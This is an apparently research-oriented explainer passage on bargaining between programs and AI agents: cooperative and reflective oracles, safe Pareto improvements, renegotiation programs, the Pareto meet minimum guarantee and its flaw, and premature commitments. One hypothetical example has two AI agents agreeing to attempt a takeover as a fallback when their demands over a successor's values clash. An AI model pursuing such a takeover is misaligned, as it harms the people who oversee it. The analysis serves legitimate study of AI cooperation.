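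A steep penalty fails for the same reason. *Cooperative Oracles* notes that other numbers in the second example could produce invalid rules. If the slope is s instead of 0.1, the first player's limit on p when the second always defects is (0.8 − 1.1s)/(2 + s). This limit is negative when s is greater than 8/11, or about 0.73. Since a probability can't be negative, the player would then refuse even mutual defection.

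If a player's rule jumps suddenly, there may also be no outcome that both players accept. Suppose the first player cooperates fully if q is at least one half and otherwise defects, while the second always cooperates with probability q = 1 − p. If the first cooperates, the second defects, so the first player's rule requires it to defect. If it defects, the second cooperates, so the rule requires it to cooperate. The first player could repair its rule by accepting any p when q is exactly one half, and both would then accept p = q = 1/2.

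Meeting the condition doesn't make an agreement valuable. The theorem guarantees that the acceptance sets meet, but they may meet only at the disagreement outcome. For example, "always defect" is a valid rule, and two players who use it agree only on mutual defection. A player with a penalty slope of 0.8 can also make its rule valid by defecting whenever its limit on p is negative. If both players in the second example do this, mutual defection is again the only outcome they both accept.

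A player's acceptance set can include outcomes worse for that player than disagreement. In the second example, the first player will cooperate with probability up to 23/70 against an opponent that always defects. At 23/70, it would lose about 0.33 and the opponent would gain about 0.66. The penalty formula allows this because it restricts only the opponent's payoff. Also requiring p to be at most 2q would rule out negative payoffs for the first player without affecting the deal at 23/30.

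### When several efficient outcomes remain

In the third example, the first player again accepts any outcome where p is at most q, but the second always cooperates and considers that fair. They both accept every outcome where q = 1. The first player's payoff is then 2 − p and the second's is 2p − 1, so every change in p helps one player and hurts the other. All these outcomes are efficient, and the second player may get anything from −1 to 1. Garrabrant's procedure picks one arbitrarily. (The renegotiation programs of DiGiovanni and colleagues use an explicit selection function to make a choice of this kind.)

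A commenter suggested repeating the procedure on the efficient outcomes until the set stopped shrinking. Garrabrant replied that this removes the structure the proof relies on. In the original game, players choose their actions independently, so any player can rule out an outcome by changing its own action. This is no longer true once only the efficient outcomes remain.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the efficient outcomes are those in which at least one player cooperates fully. If the second player cooperates with probability 0.9, the only efficient outcome is for the first to cooperate fully, which gives the first 0.8 and the second 1.1. A first player who considered this exploitative could cooperate less in the original game, but it has no other option when only efficient outcomes are allowed, so its rule may have no response to return. The efficient outcomes also form an L shape,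 which isn't convex, so Kakutani's theorem doesn't apply to them.

*Distributed Cooperation*, a later forum post, describes another way to narrow the choice. It divides the possible outcomes into small cells, and each player ranks the cells by its own payoff at their centres. The players then repeatedly change their response rules to exclude the cells they like least, while a random draw decides who must keep excluding the cells already eliminated. The post proves that this process never gets stuck while two or more cells remain. The last cell is efficient among the cells, because any cell that every player ranked higher would have outlasted it.

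A commenter found a flaw in judging cells by their centres. Three players might settle on payoffs of (2, 2, 3) when (100, 100, 3) was possible, because the centre of the cell containing the better outcome gave the third player 2.9999999. The post's author accepted the objection and proposed a weaker goal, an outcome such that no alternative makes every player better off by more than a small margin. The outcome (2, 2, 3) could still pass that test, since the third player gets 3 either way.

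### What a reflective oracle contributes

The procedure requires each player to respond to what the others do. Programs can't do this just by running each other, because each would wait for the other's output. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines a hypothetical device, called an oracle, that avoids this loop. A program can ask the oracle whether another program returns 1 with probability above a given number, even if that other program consults the same oracle. The oracle answers correctly if the true probability is above or below that number, and may answer at random if the two are equal.

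The oracle avoids paradoxes by sometimes answering randomly. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will return 1 more than half the time, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 exactly half the time, which is the case where the oracle may answer randomly. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to prove that such an oracle exists.

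They also show that players who use the oracle to choose their best responses play a Nash equilibrium, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Other response rules can do better. If both players match each other's probability of cooperation, one reflective oracle makes both defect, another makes both cooperate, and others produce outcomes in between. A cooperative oracle is roughly a reflective oracle chosen so that the outcome is efficient among those the programs' rules allow.

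This removes a weakness in an earlier program, NicerBot, which *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes as cooperating slightly more often than it expects its opponent to. Two copies of NicerBot push each other up to full cooperation, but other opponents can exploit the small excess. With a cooperative oracle, two copies of a program can reach full cooperation by exactly matching the rate at which each expects the other to cooperate.

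It is much less clear how real programs could obtain such an oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) reports that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate them with guesses that eventually settle. But the paper describes the assumption that all players use the same oracle as hard to justify. This is a serious problem for bargaining because the oracle also selects the deal, so players who favour different deals would have reason to favour different oracles.

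*Strategy Nonconvexity Induced by a Choice of Potential Oracles* (2018) explains that the known way of building an oracle for a given acceptable outcome requires continuous strategies, which return a single response that never jumps. Randomising an oracle's answers can't always produce the mixtures that Kakutani's theorem needs. For instance, a program might ask the oracle the same borderline question twice and pick one move after "yes, yes", a second after "yes, no" and a third after an initial "no". If the oracle always says yes, the program always picks the first move. If it says yes half the time, the moves have probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. No oracle can produce the mixture halfway between these two, which is 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%. This problem doesn't affect Garrabrant's three examples, because their response rules are continuous.

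### Spectators and larger groups

Larger groups also make simulation harder. Cooper and colleagues point out that if each program simulates two others, the chain of simulations may not end even when programs occasionally act without checking. If the programs share a source of randomness, a folk theorem holds again for suitably modified programs.

Garrabrant's theorem covers any finite number of players, but an extra player can make its efficiency guarantee trivial. *Cooperative Oracles* adds a third player to the Prisoner's Dilemma, one who has no actions and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two. Any increase in the prisoners' total payoff is a loss for the third player, so every outcome is efficient. If each prisoner refuses to let the other get more, the procedure may select mutual defection.

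Garrabrant solves this by recording which players each player depends on. The prisoners' payoffs and acceptance sets depend only on each other, so the procedure first finds an outcome that is efficient for the two of them and fixes their actions. It then turns to players who depend on them, such as the spectator. The prisoners therefore cooperate fully, as they would have without the spectator. With infinitely many players, this method may have no starting point, and Garrabrant has to settle for a weaker standard that even some outcomes that could be improved meet.

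The solution can fail even with three players. A commenter imagined letting the spectator award an extra payoff of 0.0000000001 to whichever prisoner it chooses. Everyone then depends on everyone else, so the spectator's preferences count in full and mutual defection is possible again. Garrabrant agreed that the prisoners should still ignore the spectator, but said he and his collaborators had not found a way to make the procedure do so.

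## Renegotiation programs and the minimum they guarantee

Garrabrant's condition ensures that the players' acceptance sets meet, but they may meet only at the disagreement outcome. Renegotiation programs leave the players' original demands unchanged and change what happens when those demands conflict. Each program works out what would happen if both sides kept to their original plans and, if the result is wasteful, looks for an outcome that is better for both. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, self-interested players are willing to use such programs, which guarantee each player a minimum payoff even if the players have badly misjudged each other. The minimum is valuable in some games but worthless in others, and one of the assumptions now looks doubtful.

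### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, study players who send representatives to play a game for them. The players can tell their representatives to consider only some of the strategies, or to value outcomes differently than the players do. A safe Pareto improvement, or SPI, is such a change to the instructions that leaves every player at least as well off as the original instructions would have, however the representatives play. The players therefore don't need to estimate how likely the representatives are to reach a deal.

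For example, suppose two countries would otherwise fight over a territory, and the first would win with probability 70%. They could instead tell their representatives to hold a lottery that gives the first country a 70% chance of getting the territory. Each country then has the same chance of getting it as it would in a war, and neither suffers the losses of fighting.

Another example, which the Center on Long-Term Risk calls a surrogate goal, changes what a representative cares about. An agent that expects threats could make its representative care about a worthless statue and give in to threats against the statue as readily as to threats against the agent's real interests. If smashing the statue is slightly easier for the threatener than doing real harm, the threatener will prefer to threaten the statue. The agent concedes about as often as before, but it loses nothing of value if the threatener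 carries out the threat.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that finding an SPI is NP-complete under certain assumptions about how the representatives play, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

DiGiovanni and colleagues define an SPI for program games as a rule that replaces each player's program with a new one. For every pair of original programs, the new pair must give each player at least as much as the original pair did, and for some pair it must give at least one player more. This definition compares the outcome when both players make the change with the outcome when neither does. A player deciding alone also has to consider that the other player might not have made the change, or might exploit it.

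### Algorithm 1: keep the demand and add a fallback

The simplest renegotiation program has two parts. Its default program is whatever the player would have submitted otherwise. Its renegotiation function assigns to each outcome a replacement that is at least as good for both players. The program then follows these steps:

1. Check whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, run the default program against it.
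2. If it is, work out the default outcome, which is what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. Apply both renegotiation functions to the default outcome. If they name the same replacement, play the owner's part in it.
4. If they name different replacements, play the owner's part in the default outcome.

Suppose each principal in the Scheduling Game submits a renegotiation program with its insisting program as the default, and both renegotiation functions replace any clash with a meeting in Slot 3. The programs check that their defaults clash and that their renegotiation functions give the same replacement, and then both pick Slot 3. Each principal gets 1 instead of 0. If one of the defaults had yielded, the meeting would have taken place in Slot 1 or Slot 2 as before.

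The replacement outcome doesn't have to settle the dispute. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AI agents negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence over those values, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they could keep these demands but agree that if the demands clash, each will attempt a takeover without the device. They would still fight, but both would prefer that to the device being triggered.

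### Why a player would include the fallback

A player might worry that offering a fallback weakens its bargaining position. Proposition 2 of DiGiovanni and colleagues addresses this worry by comparing a program with a version of it that can renegotiate, in each of three possible cases.

- If the counterpart can't renegotiate, the new program runs its default and the player gets the same payoff as before.
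- If the counterpart can renegotiate but names a different replacement, both sides play their defaults, and again nothing changes.
- If the counterpart names the same replacement, the player gets at least as much as before.

The new version is therefore never worse and may be better. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that a player who expects the same payoff from both versions chooses the one that can renegotiate, because it creates more opportunities to coordinate.

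The first two cases depend on the assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation. Under this assumption, when two programs don't end up renegotiating, each must treat the other as it would treat the other's default program. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that a player has no reason to respond differently to two programs that behave the same way towards it.

The assumption is easy to break by accident, and the paper's own example, the Scheduling Game, breaks it. The yielding program accepts Slot 1 only if the other side's code is exactly "always Slot 1". If the first principal puts that instruction inside a renegotiation program, the text no longer matches, so the yielding program picks Slot 2 and the meeting doesn't happen. If the second principal is equally likely to yield or insist, "always Slot 1" by itself earns 1.5 on average, but the renegotiation version earns nothing.

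A better yielding program would look inside a renegotiation program and respond to its default. This design seems sensible, but Proposition 2 requires the first principal to be certain that its counterpart has used it. If the counterpart's program might match literal text instead, the principal has to weigh that risk against the chance of a successful renegotiation.

### The selection problem

Algorithm 1 works only if both programs specify the same replacement. In the Scheduling Game, the first principal might want to replace a clash with Slot 1, and the second with Slot 2. Both principals would prefer either slot to missing the meeting. But because their programs specify different slots, the programs return to their defaults and the principals miss the meeting.

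Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. It also arises in the territorial dispute, where the first country might accept only a lottery that gives it a 70% chance, while the second insists on even odds. Both countries could be better off with either lottery than with war, but they still have to agree on one.

Oesterheld and Conitzer briefly suggest that a player could accept whatever improvement the other side demands, as long as it leaves no further safe improvement possible. This avoids conflict with a stubborn counterpart, but it also gives the counterpart no reason to moderate its demands. DiGiovanni and colleagues look for a fallback that a player can offer without accepting the other side's choice of improvement.

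### Algorithm 2: accept a set of outcomes

Each program can name all the replacements it would accept instead of just one. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this conditional set-valued renegotiation. Each program again checks that the other uses the same procedure and works out the default outcome. It then produces an acceptance set of outcomes at least as good for both players as the default. If the two sets overlap, a selection function picks an outcome that is efficient among those in both sets. Otherwise, both programs play their defaults.

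Suppose the first principal's set contains Slot 1, with payoffs (3, 1), and every feasible outcome that gives neither principal more. If the second principal's set is built the same way from Slot 2, the best outcome the two sets share is (1, 1). If the second principal also accepts Slot 1, the programs choose (3, 1). The first principal can therefore avoid a missed meeting with a stubborn counterpart and still get its favourite slot with a flexible one.

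The set has to depend on the other program, because an outcome that helps against one counterpart can hurt against another. Suppose the first principal accepts only a lottery that holds the meeting in Slot 1 with probability 80% and otherwise cancels it, giving average payoffs of (2.4, 0.8). One possible counterpart accepts only (1, 1), while another accepts both (1, 1) and the lottery.

| First principal accepts | Payoff against a counterpart that accepts only (1, 1) | Payoff against a counterpart that accepts both |
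|---|---|---|
| Only the lottery | 0 | 2.4 |
| The lottery and (1, 1), against everyone | 1 | 1 or 2.4 |
| The lottery, and (1, 1) only when the other side rejects the lottery | 1 | 2.4 |

In the second row, the payoff against the flexible counterpart depends on the selection function, which may pick either (1, 1) or (2.4, 0.8) because neither is better for both principals. The program in the third row gets the better result in both cases by reading the counterpart's code. DiGiovanni and colleagues make this point with a similar example, and their guarantee depends on it.

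### Choosing the selection function

The players also have to use the same selection function. If one function always picks the common outcome best for the first player and another always picks the one best for the second, choosing between them might seem to be a new bargaining problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that any result possible under one selection function is possible under every other, because each player can adjust its acceptance set to offset the choice of function. Suppose both programs accept all the efficient outcomes between (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the original selection function would pick (2, 2). If the players switch to a function that favours the first principal, they can reduce their acceptance sets to (2, 2) alone, so the new function also has to pick (2, 2).

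DiGiovanni and colleagues describe a procedure for agreeing on a selection function. Each player submits a set of instructions for every possible selection function. One player, chosen arbitrarily, names a function, and the others report in turn whether they accept it. If the players expect the same range of outcomes under every function, nobody has a reason to refuse. They still have to coordinate, but only in the way they must coordinate on a programming language.

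The argument shows that players can offset a biased function, but they may not expect each other to do so. A second principal that expects the first to keep its acceptance set unchanged would still prefer a function that favours itself. Some conflict therefore remains, though it is weaker than the original one because a player that dislikes the function can protect itself by accepting less.

### The Pareto meet minimum

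DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a fallback based on the Pareto meet minimum (PMM), the payoff pair that gives each player the least it gets in any efficient outcome. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are Slot 1, Slot 2 and lotteries between them. Each principal's lowest payoff among these is 1, so the PMM is (1, 1).

The PMM is also the result of the concession rule when both players make the most extreme efficient claims, as the two principals do if each names its favourite slot as fair. The rule can't give a player less than its PMM payoff, because any efficient outcome the other player names gives the first player at least that much.

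Armstrong's rule guarantees the PMM if everyone uses it, but Yudkowsky's version with penalties does not. If both principals claim their favourite slots and use a penalty slope of 0.1, each gets only about 0.78. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's summary of DiGiovanni and colleagues' result, mistakenly credits Yudkowsky with this guarantee. Its more important point is that Yudkowsky didn't prove that each player would choose to take part, which DiGiovanni and colleagues set out to do.

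They do so by adding particular outcomes to each player's acceptance set. A player's Pareto meet projection starts from an outcome and raises the other player's payoff to that player's PMM level, if it isn't already there, and no further. The player's own payoff may be anything from its PMM level upwards, as long as it is no lower than before. If the starting outcome is a and the PMM payoffs are m₁ and m₂, the first player's projection contains every feasible outcome (x, y) with

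x ≥ max(m₁, a₁) and y = max(m₂, a₂).

The second player's projection reverses the roles.

In the Scheduling Game, a missed meeting gives (0, 0). The first principal's projection is the line segment from (1, 1) to (3, 1), where the second principal always gets 1. The second principal's projection is the segment from (1, 1) to (1, 3). If each principal accepts only its own segment, the only outcome they both accept is (1, 1). They meet in Slot 3 and get a total of 2, whereas meeting in Slot 1 or Slot 2 would have given them a total of 4.

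A principal that was already doing well keeps its payoff. If the programs would otherwise have reached (2.4, 0.8), the first principal's projection runs from (2.4, 1) to (3, 1) and the second's runs from (2.4, 1) to (2.4, 1.6). The projections meet at (2.4, 1), so the second principal gains 0.2 and the first loses nothing.

### Why not offer more?

An even lottery between Slot 1 and Slot 2 would give each principal 2. But offering the other side more than 1 changes what it is willing to accept, so the added segment gives it only 1.

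Suppose the second principal plans to accept Slot 1, which gives it 1. If the first principal adds the segment from (1, 1) to (3, 1), the second still gets 1 wherever they settle on that segment, so it can't gain by rejecting Slot 1. But if the first also adds (2, 2), the second can remove Slot 1 from its own set but keep (2, 2), which raises its payoff from 1 to 2 and lowers the first principal's from 3 to 2.

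The first principal could instead add only its favourite outcome, (3, 1), which is at least as safe. But if the second adds only (1, 3), the sets have no outcome in common and both principals get 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that a player who expects the same payoff from a smaller set and a larger one will choose the larger, and so will add the rest of the segment. A player with any doubt about what the other will accept has a stronger reason to do this. If the first principal sees some chance that the second accepts (1, 1) but not (3, 1), adding (1, 1) raises its expected payoff.

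### The guarantee

Theorem 3 applies to any subjective equilibrium in which some player gets less than its PMM payoff. If each player extends its program by adding its projection of whatever outcome the program would otherwise have reached, the extended programs are also a subjective equilibrium under the same beliefs, and they give every player at least its PMM payoff. The players don't have to agree on a definition of fairness or predict each other correctly. The proof covers any number of players.

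The theorem has several conditions. The available outcomes must be continuous, so that the projections exist, which joint lotteries can usually ensure. Each player must also be certain of two things about its possible counterparts:

- A program that never renegotiates responds to a renegotiation program as it would to that program's default. This is the condition from Proposition 2, applied to Algorithm 2.
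- If the player adds its projection, the counterpart's acceptance set either stays the same or grows to include some of the added outcomes. The counterpart doesn't remove anything in response.

The selection function must also be transitive. If the players add outcomes that are at least as good for both as its original choice, its new choice must also be at least as good for both as the original. Suppose a function picks (1.2, 0.8) from a set that also contains (2.1, 0.7), and the players add (1.2, 1). Without transitivity, the function could switch to (2.1, 0.7). The second player's payoff would then fall from 0.8 to 0.7 because the players had added an outcome that was better for that player.

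The proof compares the original program with the extended one against each counterpart the player considers possible. If the counterpart accepts none of the added outcomes, the result doesn't change. If it accepts some and the programs had no agreement before, they now agree on an added outcome that is at least as good for both players as the default. If they already had an agreement, then by transitivity the new one is no worse for either player.

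Therefore, neither player can reduce its own payoff by extending its program. When both do so, their projections meet at an outcome that gives each player at least its PMM payoff.

The economist Matthew Rabin found the same minimum in the 1990s, in a model where players talk before they act. As DiGiovanni and colleagues explain, Rabin's players are certain to get at least their PMM payoffs if they know each other's strategies exactly, apart from any randomisation. He found that the guarantee fails if players are only assumed to act rationally given their beliefs. Theorem 3 allows players to be wrong about each other's programs. It relies instead on code that responds to the actual counterpart and on the assumption that counterparts won't punish an extension.

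### Why the guarantee can't be higher

In Proposition 5, DiGiovanni and colleagues consider games in which no two players can both get their best possible payoffs. They find that for any positive margin, however small, some subjective equilibrium satisfies the conditions of Theorem 3 but gives no player more than its PMM payoff plus that margin.

The players may fail to do better even if they renegotiate repeatedly and improve the deal in every round. Suppose each principal in the Scheduling Game expects the other to give way gradually until they reach a deal close to its own favourite slot. The first principal expects to end up with (2.99, 1.01), so it raises its offer to the second by a total of only 0.01 over all the rounds. The second expects (1.01, 2.99) and raises its offer to the first by the same amount, so they finish at (1.01, 1.01).

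A pair with more modest expectations could reach (2, 2) by the same procedure, so this result doesn't mean that players usually get so little. But no theorem that allows such optimistic beliefs can guarantee more than the PMM, and similar beliefs led both principals to insist on their favourite slots in the first place.

### How much the minimum is worth

The value of the guarantee depends on how bad disagreement is compared with each player's worst efficient outcome. The table applies the guarantee to several games.

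| Game | Payoffs without a deal | PMM | Largest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Game | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 4 |
| Pie of size 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Pie of size 1, where disagreement leads to a costly conflict | (−10, −10) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Two hours on a shared computer | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma over disk space | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 4 |

When two agents divide an ordinary pie, the guarantee adds nothing. Giving the whole pie to either agent is efficient, so an agent can get as little as 0 in an efficient outcome, the same as without a deal. If both agents claim 0.6, the concession rule gives them 0.4 each, but Theorem 3 guarantees each only 0.

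Algorithm 2 can still produce the better result. If each agent accepts any division that gives the other no more than 0.4, the best outcome the two sets share is (0.4, 0.4). The theorem doesn't show that self-interested agents would choose those sets. On this pie, the first agent's projection of a failed deal contains only divisions in which the second agent gets nothing.

The guarantee is much more valuable if the agents fight when their demands clash. If each gets −10 from a conflict, they lose 20 between them, which is twenty times the value of the pie. Moving from (−10, −10) to (0, 0) avoids that loss, even though the pie is still wasted. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than face annihilation, the guarantee rules out annihilation.

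The minimum can protect the players unevenly. In the computer-sharing example, it guarantees the first agent one hour and the second agent none. Only the first agent can use more than an hour, so every efficient arrangement gives it at least one. One efficient arrangement gives it both hours, which leaves the second agent with nothing.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the guaranteed minimum is lower than the payoff from mutual defection. It is efficient for one player to open its disk while the other keeps its own closed, and the player that opens its disk gets 0. Either player can secure at least 1 by defecting, so a guarantee of 0 is useless. The guarantee is most useful in games like the Scheduling Game, where even a player's worst efficient deal is clearly better than no deal, and in disputes where the alternative to a deal is destructive conflict.

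### The flaw in the argument

The researcher Lukas Finnveden pointed out a problem with the assumption that counterparts won't punish an extended program. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that the program offers its fallback to anyone who uses Algorithm 2, however aggressively they renegotiate, so a counterpart has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively.

For example, suppose the second principal can accept Slot 1, for a certain payoff of 1, or hold out for Slot 2. If it holds out, there is a 20% chance that the first principal's program gives way, which would give the second principal a payoff of 3. Suppose also that the second principal's program can't tell in advance which programs would give way.

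Without a fallback, holding out gives the second principal 3 with probability 20% and otherwise nothing, an average of 0.6, so it does better by accepting Slot 1. If the first principal's program offers (1, 1) as a fallback, the second principal gets 1 instead of nothing in the other 80% of cases. This raises the average from holding out to 1.4, which is better than accepting Slot 1. If the first principal's program never gives way, offering the fallback therefore reduces the first principal's payoff from 3 to 1.

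Theorem 3 still follows from the assumption that counterparts never remove outcomes in response to an extension. The original argument for this assumption was that counterparts have no good reason to remove outcomes, but the second principal in this example has a good reason to remove Slot 1 from its acceptance set. Players who recognise this may not want to extend their programs, and without the extensions there is no guarantee.

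The proposed repair would make the fallback conditional. The first principal's program would add (1, 1) only if the second's acceptance set is at least as favourable to the first as it would have been without the addition. In the example, a second principal that would otherwise have accepted Slot 1 loses the fallback if it starts to hold out. Its average payoff from holding out returns to 0.6, so it accepts Slot 1. A second principal that would have held out anyway can still get the fallback, which saves both principals from missing the meeting.

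This looks like the right kind of repair because it removes the benefit of becoming more aggressive while keeping the fallback for stubborn counterparts. But each program now has to work out how the other would have responded to a different program, and both may be doing this at once. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda says that Algorithm 2 "should be reworked" and that the repair still needs formal confirmation. No corrected version of the theorem appears to have been published. The Center's summary originally described the required beliefs as mild, but that description was withdrawn in July 2026.

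For now, Theorem 3 is better read as describing what follows if counterparts don't exploit the fallback than as proving that rational players will avoid the worst outcomes. The case for the PMM as a target remains fairly strong, since it gives the other side no more than it would get by conceding completely. The approach still needs a program that offers this minimum without making it safer for the other side to refuse everything else.

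### Commitments that players can check afterwards

Renegotiation programs require each side to read the other's code before acting, but some safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) need less transparency. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies SPIs that use ex post verifiable commitments, which the players can check afterward.

One of their methods uses a "token game". The players choose a substitute game and agree in advance how each of its outcomes will determine what they do in the original game. Their representatives play the substitute game, and the players then carry out the corresponding outcome.

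In the Scheduling Game, for instance, the assistants could each announce a slot. If both announce Slot 1 or both announce Slot 2, the principals meet in that slot, and otherwise they meet in Slot 3. Everyone then knows which slot the agreement requires, and can see whether someone has broken it by going to a different slot without inspecting the assistants' code.

If the assistants announce the slots they would otherwise have picked, this arrangement has the same effect as the renegotiation programs in the first example. It turns a missed meeting into (1, 1) and leaves successful meetings unchanged. The principals still have to agree on the substitute game, and they can disagree about whether a clash should lead to Slot 3 or to a lottery that favours one of them. Checking afterwards also helps only if the principals have a reason to keep their promise, such as a penalty for breaking it. A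 program game doesn't need such an incentive because a program cannot depart from its code.

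## What the guarantee depends on

A program always follows its code, but its owner doesn't control what the other player submits. The protocols described so far guarantee a deal only between programs that follow compatible rules and can recognise each other. The players must also adopt the protocol before they make commitments that conflict with it, and they need some assurance that it won't lead the other side to demand more.

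### Programs outside the protocol

Suppose two players bargain over a pie of size 1 in the Nash demand game. One submits a concession-rule program that claims half, and the other submits a program that demands 0.9 regardless of the code it reads. The first program concedes only half, which is less than the second demands. The first can demand 0.1, which leaves 0.9 for the other, or demand more and get nothing.

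If the second program had followed the concession rule with a claim of 0.9, the first would also have received 0.1, but the second would have received only 0.5. When the first program yields, it receives as much as it would under the rule, but the second player gains 0.4 by staying outside the protocol.

This matters if players can anticipate it. If a concession-rule program that claims half yields to outsiders with probability f, a fixed demand of 0.9 earns 0.9f on average. Following the rule earns 0.5, so the fixed demand is better when f is greater than 5/9. A program can remove the incentive by yielding with probability slightly below 5/9, as in Yudkowsky's random rejection. But that program fails to reach a deal at least 44% of the time when it meets one that demands 0.9 anyway.

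The other protocols have the same limitation. A renegotiation program runs its default against an outsider, so if the default accepts no less than half, there is no deal. Garrabrant's condition guarantees an outcome that both players accept, but that may be the disagreement outcome.

Always yielding can invite larger demands. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes a program that demands everything if it can prove that its counterpart would eventually give in, and otherwise holds out for at least half. This program gets everything from a counterpart that yields to any firm demand. Two such programs could still settle on half each, because neither would give in to a demand for everything.

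### Recognising a compatible program

A concession-rule program also has to check both its counterpart's claim and what the counterpart will demand, because a counterpart can appear to follow the rule without doing so. Suppose both programs contain a claim of 0.6, so the rule requires each to demand 0.4. If the second demands 0.6 instead, the demands add up to 1 and both are met. The second player then gets all of the 0.2 surplus that the rule would have discarded.

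The simplest check compares the other program's text with a template. The template can leave a blank for the claim, so a program that claims 0.5 still matches one that claims 0.6. The comparison always ends, because both texts are finite and neither program has to run the other. But like McAfee's test, it rejects compatible programs that are written differently, so players have to agree on a template beforehand. That should be easier than agreeing on a division, because the same template works for any claim, but it doesn't help players who have never been in contact.

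A program can instead search for a proof about the other's behaviour, as the programs of Barasz and colleagues do in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves the apparent circularity. It states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.

Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. If S were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, and both would cooperate, so S would be true. The formal system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S. Both programs then find the proof and cooperate.

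The argument depends only on what the programs do when they find a proof, so it also works for programs with different source code. Two concession-rule programs could use it to prove that each will take only what the other concedes. The search needs a limit, because a program looking for a proof that doesn't exist might otherwise run forever. If the limit is too low, the program may miss a proof about a compatible counterpart and treat that counterpart as an outsider.

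The third method is simulation. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that usually simulates how its opponent would play against it and copies that move. If the opponent does the same, this could create an endless chain of simulations. To prevent this, the program cooperates without simulating with a small probability. If that probability is 1%, a chain between two such programs has about 100 levels on average. With three players, each simulation can start two more, so the simulations may never end unless programs skip the simulation at least half the time. A simulated program might also run forever by itself, so the method needs a time limit or a guarantee that every program halts.

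Cooper and colleagues favour simulation because it treats two programs the same if they act the same, and they consider it more practical than searching for proofs. They also show that, without a shared source of randomness, simulation can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's text comparison can.

In bargaining, simulation also doesn't reveal the other program's claim if that program follows the concession rule. It only shows the other program taking what the first concedes, an amount already available to the first. The first program could instead read the claim in the code, or run the other against a test program that concedes the whole pie. Under the geometric version of the rule, the other would then take exactly its claim, unless it detected the test and behaved differently.

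### Commitments made too early

Programs that recognise each other perfectly can still fail to reach a deal if their owners have already bound them to incompatible demands. In its April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs competing for a resource. Each can bind a successor to demand 60% of it, but the other can verify this only after a delay. Both may therefore bind their successors before discovering that the demands add up to 120%.

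Each AI could instead demand 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. The Center replies that an AI may prefer a firm commitment because it expects others to exploit such a clause by demanding more. The table lists the first AI's share, then the second's, assuming for illustration that a revocable demand falls back to 40% if there is a clash.

| | Second AI's demand is firm | Second AI's demand is revocable |
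|---|---|---|
| **First AI's demand is firm** | 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| **First AI's demand is revocable** | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 |

An AI that makes a revocable demand always gets 0.4. If the other AI's demand is revocable with probability r, a firm demand gets 0.6r on average, which is better when r is above two thirds. If both AIs think r is 70%, each expects 0.42 from a firm demand, so both make firm demands and get nothing.

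An AI could also look at the other's commitment before making its own. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni explains why it might choose not to. Suppose Alice registers her program on a trusted server, which Bob can consult before choosing his own. Alice has an incentive to make her program demand more if Bob looks first, because looking suggests that he intends to adapt to her demand.

If Bob expects to get 0.2 by looking first, he may prefer to demand half without looking. He then gets 0.5 if Alice's program accepts and nothing if it doesn't, so he expects to do better this way if he thinks the chance of acceptance is above 40%. He is deliberately choosing not to look, so being more intelligent would not necessarily change his decision.

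The same problem arises if Bob's program lowers its demand whenever it detects a clash, because Alice's program can demand more from programs that do this. The concession rule avoids the problem because Alice can't increase her share by claiming more. As DiGiovanni notes, renegotiation programs avoid it too, because they depart from their defaults only if the other program makes the same demands it would have made against the default alone.

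Penalties bring back an advantage to committing first. Suppose both agents use a penalty slope of 0.1, and the first commits to a claim of 0.9 before the second chooses. If the second claims 0.5, the first gets about 0.46 and the second about 0.06. If the second claims only 0.1, the first gets 0.9 and the second gets 0.1, so a second agent that cares only about its share in this bargain will claim 0.1. Without penalties, the second agent would get 0.1 whatever it claimed, so the first agent's commitment would give it no reason to lower its claim.

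An agent might try to protect itself by refusing to learn about the other's commitments. In DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining, Alice may want to use a sophisticated program that she can't yet credibly commit to. Bob could use the delay to commit to a high demand, but he has a reason to do so only if he expects it to influence her. Alice can remove that reason by showing him that she has blocked herself from learning of his commitment. This is risky, because Bob may do the same for the same reason, and both may then make high demands.

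Theorem 3 of DiGiovanni and colleagues assumes that players commit independently of each other. The Center's unpublished work suggests that the main argument doesn't need this assumption, but the Center hasn't checked the details yet.

### Higher starting demands

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) leaves everyone at least as well off as their original programs would have. But players choose those programs, and a player that expects an SPI to make clashes less harmful may choose a more aggressive program. The Center compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks.

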